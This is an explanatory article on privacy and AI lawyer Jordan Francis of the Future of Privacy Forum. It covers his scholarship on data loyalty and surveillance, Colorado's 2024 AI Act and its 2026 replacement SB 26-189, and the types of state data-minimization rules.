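# Jordan Francis, privacy and AI law analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum

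## Education, early scholarship and role at the Future of Privacy Forum

Jordan Francis is a lawyer who analyzes American privacy and artificial intelligence (AI) legislation at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C. Francis joined as policy counsel in 2023 and became senior policy counsel in September 2025. The job consists mostly of reading state bills and statutes closely. Francis's work there includes a 2024 brief on Colorado's AI Act, a paper on data minimization (rules against collecting more personal data than a business needs) and reports comparing state privacy laws. In earlier writing, from law school and a university fellowship, Francis was more openly argumentative and called for much stricter rules than the states had adopted at the time.

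Congress had passed no general privacy statute when Francis entered the field, and states were starting to write their own. These state laws, called comprehensive privacy laws, cover personal data across industries and technologies, with exemptions. Their main duties fall on controllers, the organizations that decide why and how to use personal data. A shop that collects its customers' addresses is a controller, and a firm that only stores them on the shop's instructions is a processor. Most of these laws also give extra protection to sensitive data, such as health, biometric or precise location data.

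### Law school and first publications

Francis double-majored in mathematics and economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and earned a law degree (J.D.) from the University of Minnesota in 2022. The Cordell Institute's biography of Francis lists a concentration in intellectual property and technology law. At Minnesota, Francis cofounded the Privacy, Cybersecurity, and Technology Law Association, which helps students find work in the field, and was a managing editor of the *Minnesota Law Review*.

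That journal published Francis's student note on *Schrems II* in December 2021. In that 2020 judgment, the European Union's top court struck down Privacy Shield, a program that more than 5,300 American organizations relied on to transfer personal data from Europe. In *CJEU Déjà Vu*, Francis (2021) proposed a "Privacy Shield Enabling Act" that would narrow American surveillance of Europeans, limit how long the government could keep their data and let them sue over it. Francis considered targeted surveillance reform more prudent than a comprehensive federal privacy law, and wrote about such reform for a wider readership in *Modest US surveillance reform to enable an enhanced Privacy Shield program* (2022). President Biden instead signed an executive order in October 2022, and the European Commission accepted the American commitments the following July, according to the International Center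 for Law & Economics' *Schrems III* (2023).

Francis was a research fellow at the Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law at Washington University in St. Louis during the 2022–23 academic year, and he remains a nonresident fellow there. Neil Richards, a law professor at the university, directs the institute, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, is a fellow. By then, Richards and Hartzog had been writing together about trust and privacy for years.

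Francis was the sole author of one work from that year, *The Battle for the Soul of the GDPR* (2023), which examined €390 million in fines that Ireland's data regulator announced against Meta under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Irish regulator and a board of its European counterparts had disagreed over whether Meta could justify behavioral advertising, which uses records of what people do online, as necessary to perform its contract with users. Francis sided with the board and criticized the Irish approach as a procedural formalism that can normalize the data use it is supposed to police. The data minimization paper, two years later, was framed around the same contrast between procedural and substantive rules.

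### Commercial surveillance and the FTC

In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission asked the public whether it should write new rules for companies that collect, analyze, keep and sell consumer data. It did so in an advance notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security*, the step at which an agency gathers views before drafting a rule. Richards, Hartzog and Francis spent months on a reply, *Comments of the Cordell Institute on the Prevalence of Commercial Surveillance...*, which the institute filed that November.

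In the comments, the Cordell Institute (2022) first defended the agency's term "commercial surveillance" as accurate because companies track, identify and classify people online for profit. It then criticized "notice and choice", the American practice of treating people who use a service as having agreed to whatever its privacy policy discloses. The institute argued that nobody can read and weigh all those policies, and that the resulting "consent" mostly protects the company.

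The comments' remaining argument was that disloyal surveillance met the FTC's legal test for unfairness. Under that test, the agency may act against a practice that causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The comments argued that disloyal surveillance leaves people worse off, that their dependence on the platforms makes it hard to avoid, and that it damages the market so badly that it cancels any benefit. The last claim is a strong one, because the test calls for weighing benefits against injuries and the comments left no benefits to weigh. But the institute wanted the agency to target disloyal data collection, not to ban all commercial data collection.

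### The duty of data loyalty

The fellowship's most ambitious product was *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023). It offers state legislatures a model statute that attempts to define disloyalty in law, with an accompanying essay explaining the drafting choices. The *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published it in a symposium issue dated 2023, although one listing dates the essay May 16, 2024.

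Before Francis's involvement, Richards and Hartzog had argued for a duty of loyalty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* and answered critics who found the idea vague or feared it would harm targeted advertising. The three-author essay adds statutory text. It argues that European privacy law works because it rests on fundamental rights to privacy and data protection, and that American copies of European rules are weak because the United States has no equivalent constitutional commitment. The essay proposes loyalty as the missing foundation.

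The statute has two layers. The top layer is a broad primary duty that bars a company from handling personal data, or designing technology, in a way that conflicts with the best interests of the people who trust it ("trusting parties" in the statute). A conflict exists when the company's share of the benefits is disproportionate to the risk that those people bear, individually and collectively. Companies may still act in their own interest, as long as they don't do so at their users' expense.

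Two limits narrow the duty. The first is "exposure", meaning how vulnerable a person has become by handing over data or relying on the service. In the essay's example, Google has no duty to remind Android users to brush their teeth before bed, but a dental health app might, depending on what it promised. Neither Google nor the app may sell its users' data to insurers who would use it against them. The second limit is a reasonable-person standard, so companies don't have to work out what each user privately wants.

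Below the primary duty come five narrower and stricter ones:

| Subsidiary duty | What the model statute requires |
|---|---|
| Collection | Collect, use or transfer only data strictly necessary and proportionate to a requested product or service, or to a "legitimate interest" of the company |
| Personalization | No advertising based on tracking people across different businesses' sites and apps; other targeted ads only if they do not conflict with users' best interests |
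| Gatekeeping | Bind recipients of data by contract, keep data secure and guard against scraping |
| Influencing | No unfair, deceptive or abusive design |
| Mediation | On services where people interact, reasonable steps against harassment and addiction-like use, with safeguards at the most protective setting by default |

Consent plays almost no part in the model statute. A practice has to be acceptable on its merits, whereas under notice and choice a company can justify a bad practice by getting the user to click "agree". The essay compares this to food safety law, under which a shopper cannot consent to unsafe food.

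The statute would bind most private organizations that act as controllers. It exempts governments and the contractors that handle data for them, a congressionally designated clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and small businesses. A business counts as small if, over three years, its average annual revenue was at most $41 million and it handled the data of no more than 200,000 people a year, not counting routine payment data. Data brokers, which make their money from data about people they never deal with directly, cannot claim the small-business exemption. But companies would owe the primary duty only to people who have a relationship with them, and Richards and colleagues concede that brokers and advertising networks would need further rules. The statute also excludes employee data. According to a footnote, this exclusion carries over from the bill they used as a template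 and does not reflect a judgment that workers deserve less protection.

State attorneys general, district attorneys and city lawyers could sue for injunctions, damages and civil penalties. Two years after the law took effect, individuals and classes could also sue over breaches of the loyalty duties and certain other sections. They could recover compensation or restitution, and a court could order the company to give up its gains, which may be easier to measure than the financial losses that privacy plaintiffs often struggle to prove. Arbitration clauses and waivers signed in advance would not block a suit.

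Much of the model statute's language is deliberately borrowed from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that cleared a House committee in 2022 but never became law, and from a state adaptation of it by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. The borrowing was meant to show that loyalty could fit into text legislators had already negotiated. The federal bill allowed data use that was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a purpose on a fixed list. The model statute raises the threshold to "strictly necessary" but replaces the list with the open-ended legitimate interest exception, on the ground that lists go out of date.

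That exception looks like the weakest part of the draft. A legitimate interest is a lawful aim that does not conflict with people's best interests, so where the exception applies, the strict rule on collection depends on the same broad standard it was meant to make more precise. The plan was for regulations and lawsuits to fill in the content. The wording is also inconsistent. The essay at one point defines a conflict as a "significantly disproportionate" split of benefits, but the statutory text in the appendix omits "significantly", a difference that would matter a good deal to a company defending itself in court.

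### The AI accountability letter

The model statute has a section on algorithms, carried over from the federal bill, that would require yearly assessments of systems posing a consequential risk of harm. The authors addressed AI more directly in a letter dated June 12, 2023, to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy. In April, the NTIA had asked in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) what measures would make AI systems accountable.

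In *Comments of the Cordell Institute on AI Accountability* (2023), Richards, Hartzog and Francis argued mainly that audits, assessments and certifications fall short, though they thought audits could work well if backed by substantive rules. They called rules built around transparency and bias mitigation "AI half-measures" because, on their own, such rules give the appearance of governance without making anyone liable for harm. They preferred flexible bans on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, which apply whatever the technology. The NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments in total, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

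### The Future of Privacy Forum

The Future of Privacy Forum's staff entry for Francis, *Jordan Francis* (2023), dates from September 5, 2023. Francis (2025) announced on the social network Bluesky on September 26, 2025, a promotion to senior policy counsel.

Francis's role changed with the move to FPF. The Cordell papers argued for particular laws, while FPF's current staff biography describes Francis's work on the U.S. Legislation team as "expert, independent analysis" of federal, state and local consumer privacy rules. That work starts with tracking legislation. FPF maintains a chart of when state privacy laws and their amendments take effect, and counted more than twenty significant laws in force by July 2025. In a post on September 23 of that year, Francis noted that a Massachusetts Senate committee had substituted a new comprehensive privacy bill for an earlier one, and set out to show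 what had changed between the drafts. Two days later, news came that the Senate had passed the new bill 40–0. In October, Francis noted that a $530,000 settlement with Sling TV was the year's fifth under California's privacy law.

The team uses the tracking to write comparisons and explainers for lawmakers, companies and other readers. FPF has also submitted comments to regulators on Vermont's rules for online services that children use. Francis's recent posts for the organization cover Delaware's revised privacy law and the dispute over what counts as "biometric data".

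Companies fund a good part of the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) work. Jules Polonetsky, FPF's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2019 that leading foundations and more than 150 companies supported the organization. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019), he presented FPF as a meeting place for corporate privacy officers, academics and consumer advocates. FPF also thanked its "corporate and foundation supporters" in its *2020 Annual Report* (2021).

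The day after FPF's launch, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) mocked it as a privacy group that telecom companies had set up for themselves. In *Telecoms Fund Their Own Privacy Group ROFLMAO*, the ACLU noted that neither it nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, had heard of FPF before. About a decade later, Bloomberg Law investigated how Google and Facebook were trying to steer privacy legislation. According to a summary on the privacy news site PogoWasRight, the investigation covered seven think tanks, including FPF and the Brookings Institution, that together received $1.5 million in the 18 months to the end of 2018.

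The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) lists its advisers and their employers on its *Advisory Board* page. The advisers include the chief privacy officers of the data broker Acxiom and the payroll company ADP, as well as professors from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania. According to the page, advisers serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse FPF's positions, so a paper by Francis does not necessarily represent Acxiom's view. The disclaimer does not settle whether corporate money affects which questions FPF asks or how gently it states its answers.

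In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded answers from Polonetsky about FPF's federal grants. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz alleged that FPF had used grant money to push states toward AI laws in line with the Biden administration's agenda. He also accused FPF of quietly retitling a 2024 press release to remove a reference to Biden's executive order on AI. In particular, he targeted FPF's Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a network of state lawmakers that, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, FPF had presented as neutral.

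The bills associated with that group also drew criticism from the other side. An article that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reposted as *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work* reports that consumer groups disliked an exemption for decisions with "sufficient human review", because one employee could rubber-stamp whatever the software produced. FPF was thus criticized both for being too close to industry and for helping to regulate it.

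### Co-authors

Several colleagues share bylines with Francis. An earlier version of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Staff* page lists Keir Lamont as director for U.S. Legislation, Tatiana Rice as deputy director and Bailey Sanchez as senior counsel. By late 2025, the page listed Rice as senior director and Justine Gluck as a policy analyst for AI policy and legislation, and no longer included Lamont or Sanchez.

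About half of Francis's early work was joint. Francis wrote the student note, the opinion piece and the GDPR essay alone, and the FTC comments, the NTIA letter and the loyalty statute with Richards and Hartzog. The work at FPF looks similarly mixed. In the 2025 posts, Francis claims as individual work the data minimization paper, the 2024 report on state comprehensive privacy laws and an article on Minnesota's statute. Two other pieces are joint, a brief with Gluck on California's new regulations for automated decisions and a review of the year in state privacy law with David Stauss, a privacy lawyer outside FPF.

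## The 2024 brief on Colorado's AI Act and what became of the law

Francis co-wrote an FPF policy brief on the Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) went through the statute provision by provision and added their own observations. The byline does not show who wrote which parts. The three described the act as the first American law to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively. They thought it might become the first such law in force anywhere, since it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

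Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The state postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower statute, SB 26-189. The brief had warned that the act might change, since a legislative task force was due to review it.

### How the 2024 law was to work

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used to make a consequential decision or as a "substantial factor" in one. A consequential decision was one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, finance, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. A substantial factor was anything an AI system generated that helped to make the decision and could alter the outcome. That standard is easy to meet, because even a score that a manager reads and then disregards might have been capable of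 changing the manager's mind.

The Act's list of exclusions included calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and video games, unless someone used them to make such decisions. Rice and colleagues expected critics to find the list redundant. They guessed that the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had added it to win support and to avoid the kind of complaints California's privacy regulator had received that its draft rules were too broad.

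The act's central duty required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic such as race, age, disability or sex. A company that met the act's other requirements received a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general could try to disprove.

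Those other requirements depended on the company's role. Developers had to tell deployers a system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how they had tested it for discrimination. They also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems. If a developer discovered that a system had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

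Deployers had more duties. They needed a risk management program, and a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was one standard for judging it. Every year, they had to complete an impact assessment and check that the system was not discriminating. They also had to repeat the assessment within 90 days of any substantial modification and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. Rice and colleagues compared this division of duties to the one between controllers and processors in privacy law, where the heavier duties also fall on the party that controls the use.

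A deployer would have to notify people by the time it used the system to make a decision about them. After an adverse decision, it would have to give the principal reasons, explain how much the system contributed, and identify the types and sources of data used. The person could correct inaccurate data and appeal. The appeal would have to allow human review if technically feasible, unless review was not in the person's best interest, an exception meant for cases where delay could endanger someone.

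Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and that it followed the NIST framework or another recognized one.

### What Rice, Lamont and Francis observed

State privacy laws usually exempt businesses below a certain revenue or volume of data. The Colorado AI Act had no such threshold, which is the first observation Rice and colleagues make. Small deployers got only a partial exemption. Those with fewer than 50 full-time employees that did not train the system on their own data could skip the risk management program, the impact assessments and the public statement about their systems.

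The exemption came from a Connecticut bill that Colorado used as a model. The bill's sponsor had defended it as relief for small businesses that buy products such as hiring tools off the shelf. Rice and colleagues answered that a company's size may not reflect the risk its system poses. They also cited the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring. This is one of the brief's stronger points, because buying a tool ready-made does not make it fairer.

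They inferred that the act's duty of care probably did not impose strict liability, under which a company is liable for harm however careful it was. The act required only reasonable care and did not prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright, as bills in California and the District of Columbia would have. They thought enforcers would more likely apply a proportionality test that took account of the circumstances and industry standards. No court had the chance to confirm this reading.

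The act also appeared to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. For instance, a hiring tool that marks down applicants for gaps in employment could screen out more women than men without anyone intending it. Polis had urged legislators to focus on intentional discrimination instead. Federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates argued that a rule against AI discrimination needs to cover disparate impact. They seem to have the better argument, since there is rarely evidence that anyone intended software to be biased.

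Deployers had to look for discrimination, but the act prescribed no particular test. New York City's Local Law 144 does prescribe audits, and critics had faulted it for relying on undeveloped standards or the wrong metrics. Colorado's approach avoided that problem, but civil society advocates thought it would give companies too much room to declare their own systems fair. The brief reports this complaint without taking a side. A year earlier, Francis had signed a letter arguing that audits and assessments fall short without substantive rules behind them.

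How the act would fit with existing civil rights law was the least settled matter. The definition reached only "unlawful" treatment or impact, which suggested to Rice and colleagues that the sponsor wanted to confirm that existing law applies to AI, not to expand it. Industry critics said the overlap created uncertainty, and civil society groups worried that it might weaken rights people already had. The brief lists several questions that the text left open:

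- Could the attorney general bring two discrimination claims over the same conduct?
- Could individuals use a company's disclosures in their own civil rights cases?
- Could a company facing a civil rights suit cite its compliance with the AI act as a defense?

Rice and colleagues expected litigation to settle many of these unless legislators or the attorney general got there first.

They also recorded industry's objection to the reporting duty for developers, which went further than the Connecticut bill. Companies argued that developers are badly placed to discover discrimination by their customers. The brief adds that one biased result is hard to tell apart from an illegal pattern. Civil society groups criticized the exception for trade secrets as a potential loophole.

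### Why Colorado replaced the law

When Polis signed the act, he voiced doubts about its effect on innovation. Negotiations over a revision failed in 2025, and the governor then convened a working group. Rodriguez put most of its proposals into SB 26-189, which he introduced on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6. FPF dates the signing to May 15, but the legislature's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), gives May 14, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) covered the signing that day.

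FPF's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* explains why the state changed the law. This explanation should not be credited to Francis, because the text of the post names no author and Rice alone made the accompanying chart. According to FPF, some industry groups argued that compliance costs would burden small businesses most. Political opinion turned against regulation in 2025, and other states failed to pass comparable laws, which left Colorado an outlier. A coalition of labor, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups continued to defend the original act.

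FPF also suggested that companies want different kinds of law. A large, cautious company may prefer detailed duties because it can then prove it complied. A startup may rather risk a lawsuit than spend scarce money on compliance. This is plausible, though FPF named no companies that had taken either position. Senator Rodriguez accepted the result but told Colorado Public Radio, "It's not as comprehensive and I am not happy with that," as quoted in IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

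Elon Musk's AI company xAI added to the pressure in April 2026 by challenging the 2024 act, particularly its requirements on algorithmic discrimination, under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. The Justice Department moved to intervene. According to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. In the comparison chart *SB 189*, Rice mentions only the attorney general's statement that he would not enforce the act until he had finished his rules.

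EPIC pointed out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law removed many of the provisions xAI had attacked, which could make some or all of its claims moot. Mills (2026) reported in early October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that the litigation was continuing. It is unclear what the court still has to decide.

### What SB 26-189 dropped and what it kept

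The replacement law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that processes personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about people. It no longer refers to high-risk AI. The table compares the 2024 act, as Rice and colleagues described it, with the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Subject | Colorado AI Act (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
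|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision, or helps make it and could alter the outcome | ADMT whose output is more than a minor factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No separate duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Required, except of small deployers | Not required |
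| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Not required |
| Notice before the decision | Purpose and plain description of the system, with contact details | Statement that the deployer uses ADMT, and how to learn more |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the ADMT's role; details of the data on request |
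| Human review | If technically feasible and in the person's best interest | If commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix violations | A defense for companies that cure the problem and follow a recognized framework | 60 days after the attorney general's notice, if a cure is possible; this rule expires in 2030 |

The change in the first row matters most in borderline cases. The manager who reads a score and disregards it would probably fall outside the new law because the score did not affect the outcome, though it could be hard to prove what influenced the decision.

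The 2026 law may, however, reach more kinds of decisions. Rice noted that a decision now needs only to "relate to" a covered field, and that the law covers data-driven pricing more explicitly. FPF's post states that both laws address the same fields, but the signed act omits legal services. FPF also reads the employment provisions as limited to hiring. The law firm Fisher Phillips reads them more broadly, and its *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* states that the rules also concern promotion, pay and discipline.

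"Commercially reasonable" gives a company more room to refuse human review than "technically feasible" did, since a review can be possible and still cost too much. But the new act strengthens the review itself by defining what it must involve. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and may not default to the software's output. Rice and colleagues predicted in 2024 that people would ask the attorney general to clarify "technically feasible", and the new phrase will need clarifying just as much.

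SB 26-189 settles some of the questions the brief left open. Compliance with it is no defense to a claim under any other law, and a company cannot excuse discrimination by blaming the software. A court that finds unlawful discrimination must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed to it. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The dispute over disparate impact is again a matter for ordinary anti-discrimination law, not the AI statute.

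The brief's point about size thresholds held up best, since the new law has none either and drops even the partial exemption for small deployers. The brief also suggested that a right to appeal automated decisions, which Minnesota had just adopted in a similar form, could become a standard feature of state laws. Colorado kept that right when it revised its law and removed most of the other provisions.

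### A rejected job applicant under both laws

Suppose a firm with 40 full-time employees buys a ready-made tool that scores résumés. The firm interviews the ten highest scorers and rejects everyone else, including an applicant whose work history the tool recorded incorrectly.

Under the 2024 act, the tool would have been high-risk because its scores determined who got an interview. The firm was small enough to skip the risk management program, the annual impact assessment and the public statement, as long as it did not train the tool on its own data. It would still have had to take reasonable care to protect the applicant from discrimination and tell the applicant about the tool. After the rejection, it would have had to give its principal reasons, let the applicant correct the work history, and offer an appeal. If the firm had found out the tool was discriminating, it would have had 90 days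 to inform the attorney general.

Under SB 26-189, the firm can give the advance notice through a prominent link on its application page. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. If the applicant asks, the firm must also give the name and maker of the tool and the categories and sources of the data, as far as the vendor has supplied them. The firm no longer has to give the principal reasons for the decision, so applicants may learn that a tool ranked the résumés without learning why theirs ranked low.

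The applicant can have the work history corrected but not the score, because the right of correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. The applicant can also ask for a human review, which a firm of 40 with hundreds of applications might call commercially unreasonable. The act sets no deadline for that review. According to a legislative staff summary (Vivek, 2026, in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*), deployers must answer requests within 30 days, but in the signed text the 30 days apply only to the notice of the adverse decision.

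The firm has lost its exemption, but this makes little difference because the three duties it could have skipped under the 2024 law no longer exist for anyone. It must now keep records for three years, but it no longer has a duty of care or a duty to report discrimination. A large employer benefits much more, because it would have had to carry out all the assessments. An applicant who suspects discrimination has to rely on existing law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and on whatever information the notices contain. The firm cannot use its contract with the vendor to pass on liability for its own part in any discrimination.

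### The attorney general's role

Rice and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Colorado's attorney general "may be poised to play a leading national role" in setting AI governance standards. They reasoned that the attorney general could decide which risk management frameworks satisfied the act, and that companies across the country might then adopt the approved ones. SB 26-189 abolished both the risk programs and the defense tied to the frameworks, so the attorney general no longer has any frameworks to approve.

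The office still has a good deal of power. By January 1, 2027, it must adopt rules on the notices after adverse decisions and on the rights to correction and human review. Rice's chart of the bill as introduced describes the rulemaking power as limited to a few subjects, but the signed act lets the attorney general write rules on any part of it. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) reads the act the same way. The legislature set aside $46,190 and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position, which is a modest budget for a national role.

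Attorney General Phil Weiser's office filed draft rules on August 11, 2026, and issued a revised draft on October 6. According to Fisher Phillips, the August draft went well beyond the statute in specifying what employers must tell rejected applicants, who may conduct a human review and which records employers must keep. At an October 26 hearing, businesses in technology, banking and other industries objected to possible conflicts with existing laws and to the short compliance period, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

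In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules, a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind future enforcement, a fair point, since the final rules may arrive only weeks before the law takes effect. The advocacy groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

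The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's new regulations on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC* in November that the two differ widely in whom they cover, since California's regulations leave out businesses below certain thresholds, while Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. Companies that operate in both states will have to work with two sets of definitions.

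## Data minimization and the three kinds of state rule

In May 2024, Maryland's governor signed a privacy law with an unusually strict rule on data minimization. All such rules limit companies to the personal data they need for some purpose, and the dispute is over which purposes should count. Most states let the company name the purpose, but Maryland's law ties it to the product or service the customer asked for.

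Francis first explained this difference later that May in an article for IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. *Data Minimization's Substantive Turn* (Francis, 2025) is a white paper that expands on the article. *Prepared Remarks of Jordan Francis* (Francis, 2026) is a ten-minute version for two Vermont legislative committees on February 4, 2026.

### The three rules

Fourteen of the nineteen comprehensive privacy laws that states enacted between 2018 and 2024 contain what Francis calls procedural data minimization. A company may collect only data that is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for the purposes it has disclosed. It needs consent to use the data for an unrelated new purpose or to process sensitive data at all. Francis calls these rules procedural because they depend on disclosure and consent rather than on what the company does with the data.

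The wording comes from the GDPR, but Francis warns against assuming it has the same effect. In Europe, a company also needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or the performance of a contract, before it may process anyone's data. American state laws don't require this, so a company can generally make a purpose lawful by disclosing it.

California's statute reads much like the procedural laws, but its 2023 regulations go further. They require a disclosed purpose to match what consumers reasonably expect, unless it is compatible with the context in which the business collected the data or the consumer has consented. Five factors determine what consumers reasonably expect:

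- the relationship between the consumer and the business
- the type, nature and amount of data
- where the data comes from and how the business collects it
- how specific, prominent and clear the disclosures are
- how apparent it is to the consumer that other companies are involved

A business has to weigh the factors together, from the standpoint of a reasonable consumer. California's privacy agency gave the example of a flashlight app, whose users would not expect it to collect data unrelated to providing a flashlight. Francis classifies the rule as a hybrid because disclosure matters under this test but is not decisive.

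Maryland has the rule Francis calls substantive, with separate tests for personal and sensitive data. A company may collect personal data only if doing so is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. It may collect, process or share sensitive data only if doing so is "strictly necessary" for the same purpose, and it may not sell sensitive data at all. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* points out that companies therefore cannot comply just by rewriting their privacy notices.

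However, the test for ordinary personal data applies only to collection. A company that has validly collected such data may use it for any adequately disclosed purpose, as in most other states.

Iowa, Rhode Island and Utah had no general minimization rule. Maryland took its two-level test from the failed federal bill of 2022. Two narrower laws, Washington's on health data and New York's on children's data, contain similar limits and expressly accept consent as an alternative to necessity.

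### A free news site under each rule

The white paper's most useful example is a news website. If the site sold subscriptions, few people would dispute that it needs payment details and an identifier to recognize the subscriber. But many news sites are free and funded by advertising. Francis asks whether such a site must use only contextual advertising, which matches ads to the page, or may also track what its readers do elsewhere. He doesn't answer this state by state in the white paper, so the table shows the likely results of applying the three rules as he describes them.

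| What the site does | Procedural rule | California | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches ads to the article | Allowed if disclosed | Probably allowed, since readers expect ads | Probably allowed, since this takes little data |
| Tracks readers across other sites to target ads | Allowed if disclosed, but readers may opt out | Doubtful without prominent disclosure or consent | Unclear; depends on whether advertising counts as necessary |
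| Uses precise location for local ads | Needs opt-in consent | Doubtful, and readers may be able to limit it | Probably barred as not strictly necessary |
| Sells precise location | Needs opt-in consent, though some states have since banned it | Hard to justify without consent | Barred even with consent |

Tracking across sites is the most contested case. In a procedural state, the site can comply by disclosing the tracking in a sentence of its privacy notice. In California, the site would have difficulty with the first and last factors, because readers came for news and cannot see the advertising networks involved.

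In Maryland, the answer depends on whether a site's need for ad revenue counts as a need for the data. Advertising pays for the articles, but the site could deliver the same articles without any data about the reader. Francis finds some support in the statute for the more permissive reading, because a right to opt out of targeted advertising implies that companies may collect data for it. That is a good argument for ordinary data, but not for precise location. It also doesn't settle whether a site that could survive on less profitable ads must use them, which Francis asks but doesn't answer.

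### What the Maryland rule leaves unclear

Maryland's law has two grades of necessity but does not define "necessary." Francis suggests that companies could borrow California's factors or European guidance on what is necessary to perform a contract. Under the European guidance, necessity depends on the essential elements of the contract and what an ordinary user would expect. Following it would be the cautious choice because it is narrow enough to exclude product improvement. Francis does not argue that Maryland's law has to be read that way.

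"Requested" is no easier to interpret. Customers mostly choose from what companies offer and seldom request a service in the ordinary sense. If clicking "I agree" counts as a request, a company can justify almost any collection with a pop-up. A rule probably meant to reduce reliance on consent could then produce more consent prompts, and worse ones, because a request might not have to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, as consent legally must be. Francis considers relying on such clicks a risky strategy for companies. If the service would be no different for the customer without the data, an enforcer may not accept that a click made the data necessary.

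Maryland's law also leaves unclear whether real consent overrides the limit on collection. It lets a company process ordinary personal data for an otherwise incompatible purpose if the consumer agrees, and it defines "process" to include collecting. Read literally, these provisions permit any collection of ordinary data with consent. Francis notes the opposite reading in a footnote, that the specific limit on collection prevails over the general clause on processing. That reading seems stronger, because Washington's legislators explicitly wrote "necessity or consent" into their health privacy law, and Maryland's could have done the same.

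Companies could also make the rule ineffective by bundling extra features into a product. New York's attorney general gave the example of a cooking app that uses location data to show nearby groceries when a user looks up a recipe. If the company may define the grocery feature as part of the product, Francis writes, the substantive rule could work just like a procedural one. The attorney general's May 2025 guidance on the children's data law partly addresses this problem. A budgeting service that clearly markets itself as tracking spending may track spending, but a company cannot escape the law by marketing behavioral advertising as part of its core service. Francis thought this approach could be useful in Maryland and Washington too.

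Companies that do not deal directly with consumers face a more basic problem, because consumers have not requested anything from them. If "collection" includes buying data, Maryland's law could prohibit the purchase of personal data altogether, unless consent makes it lawful.

### Training AI models

Francis expects substantive rules to affect product development generally and AI development most of all, because training takes vast amounts of data. The size of the effect depends on whether a law limits collecting data or processing it.

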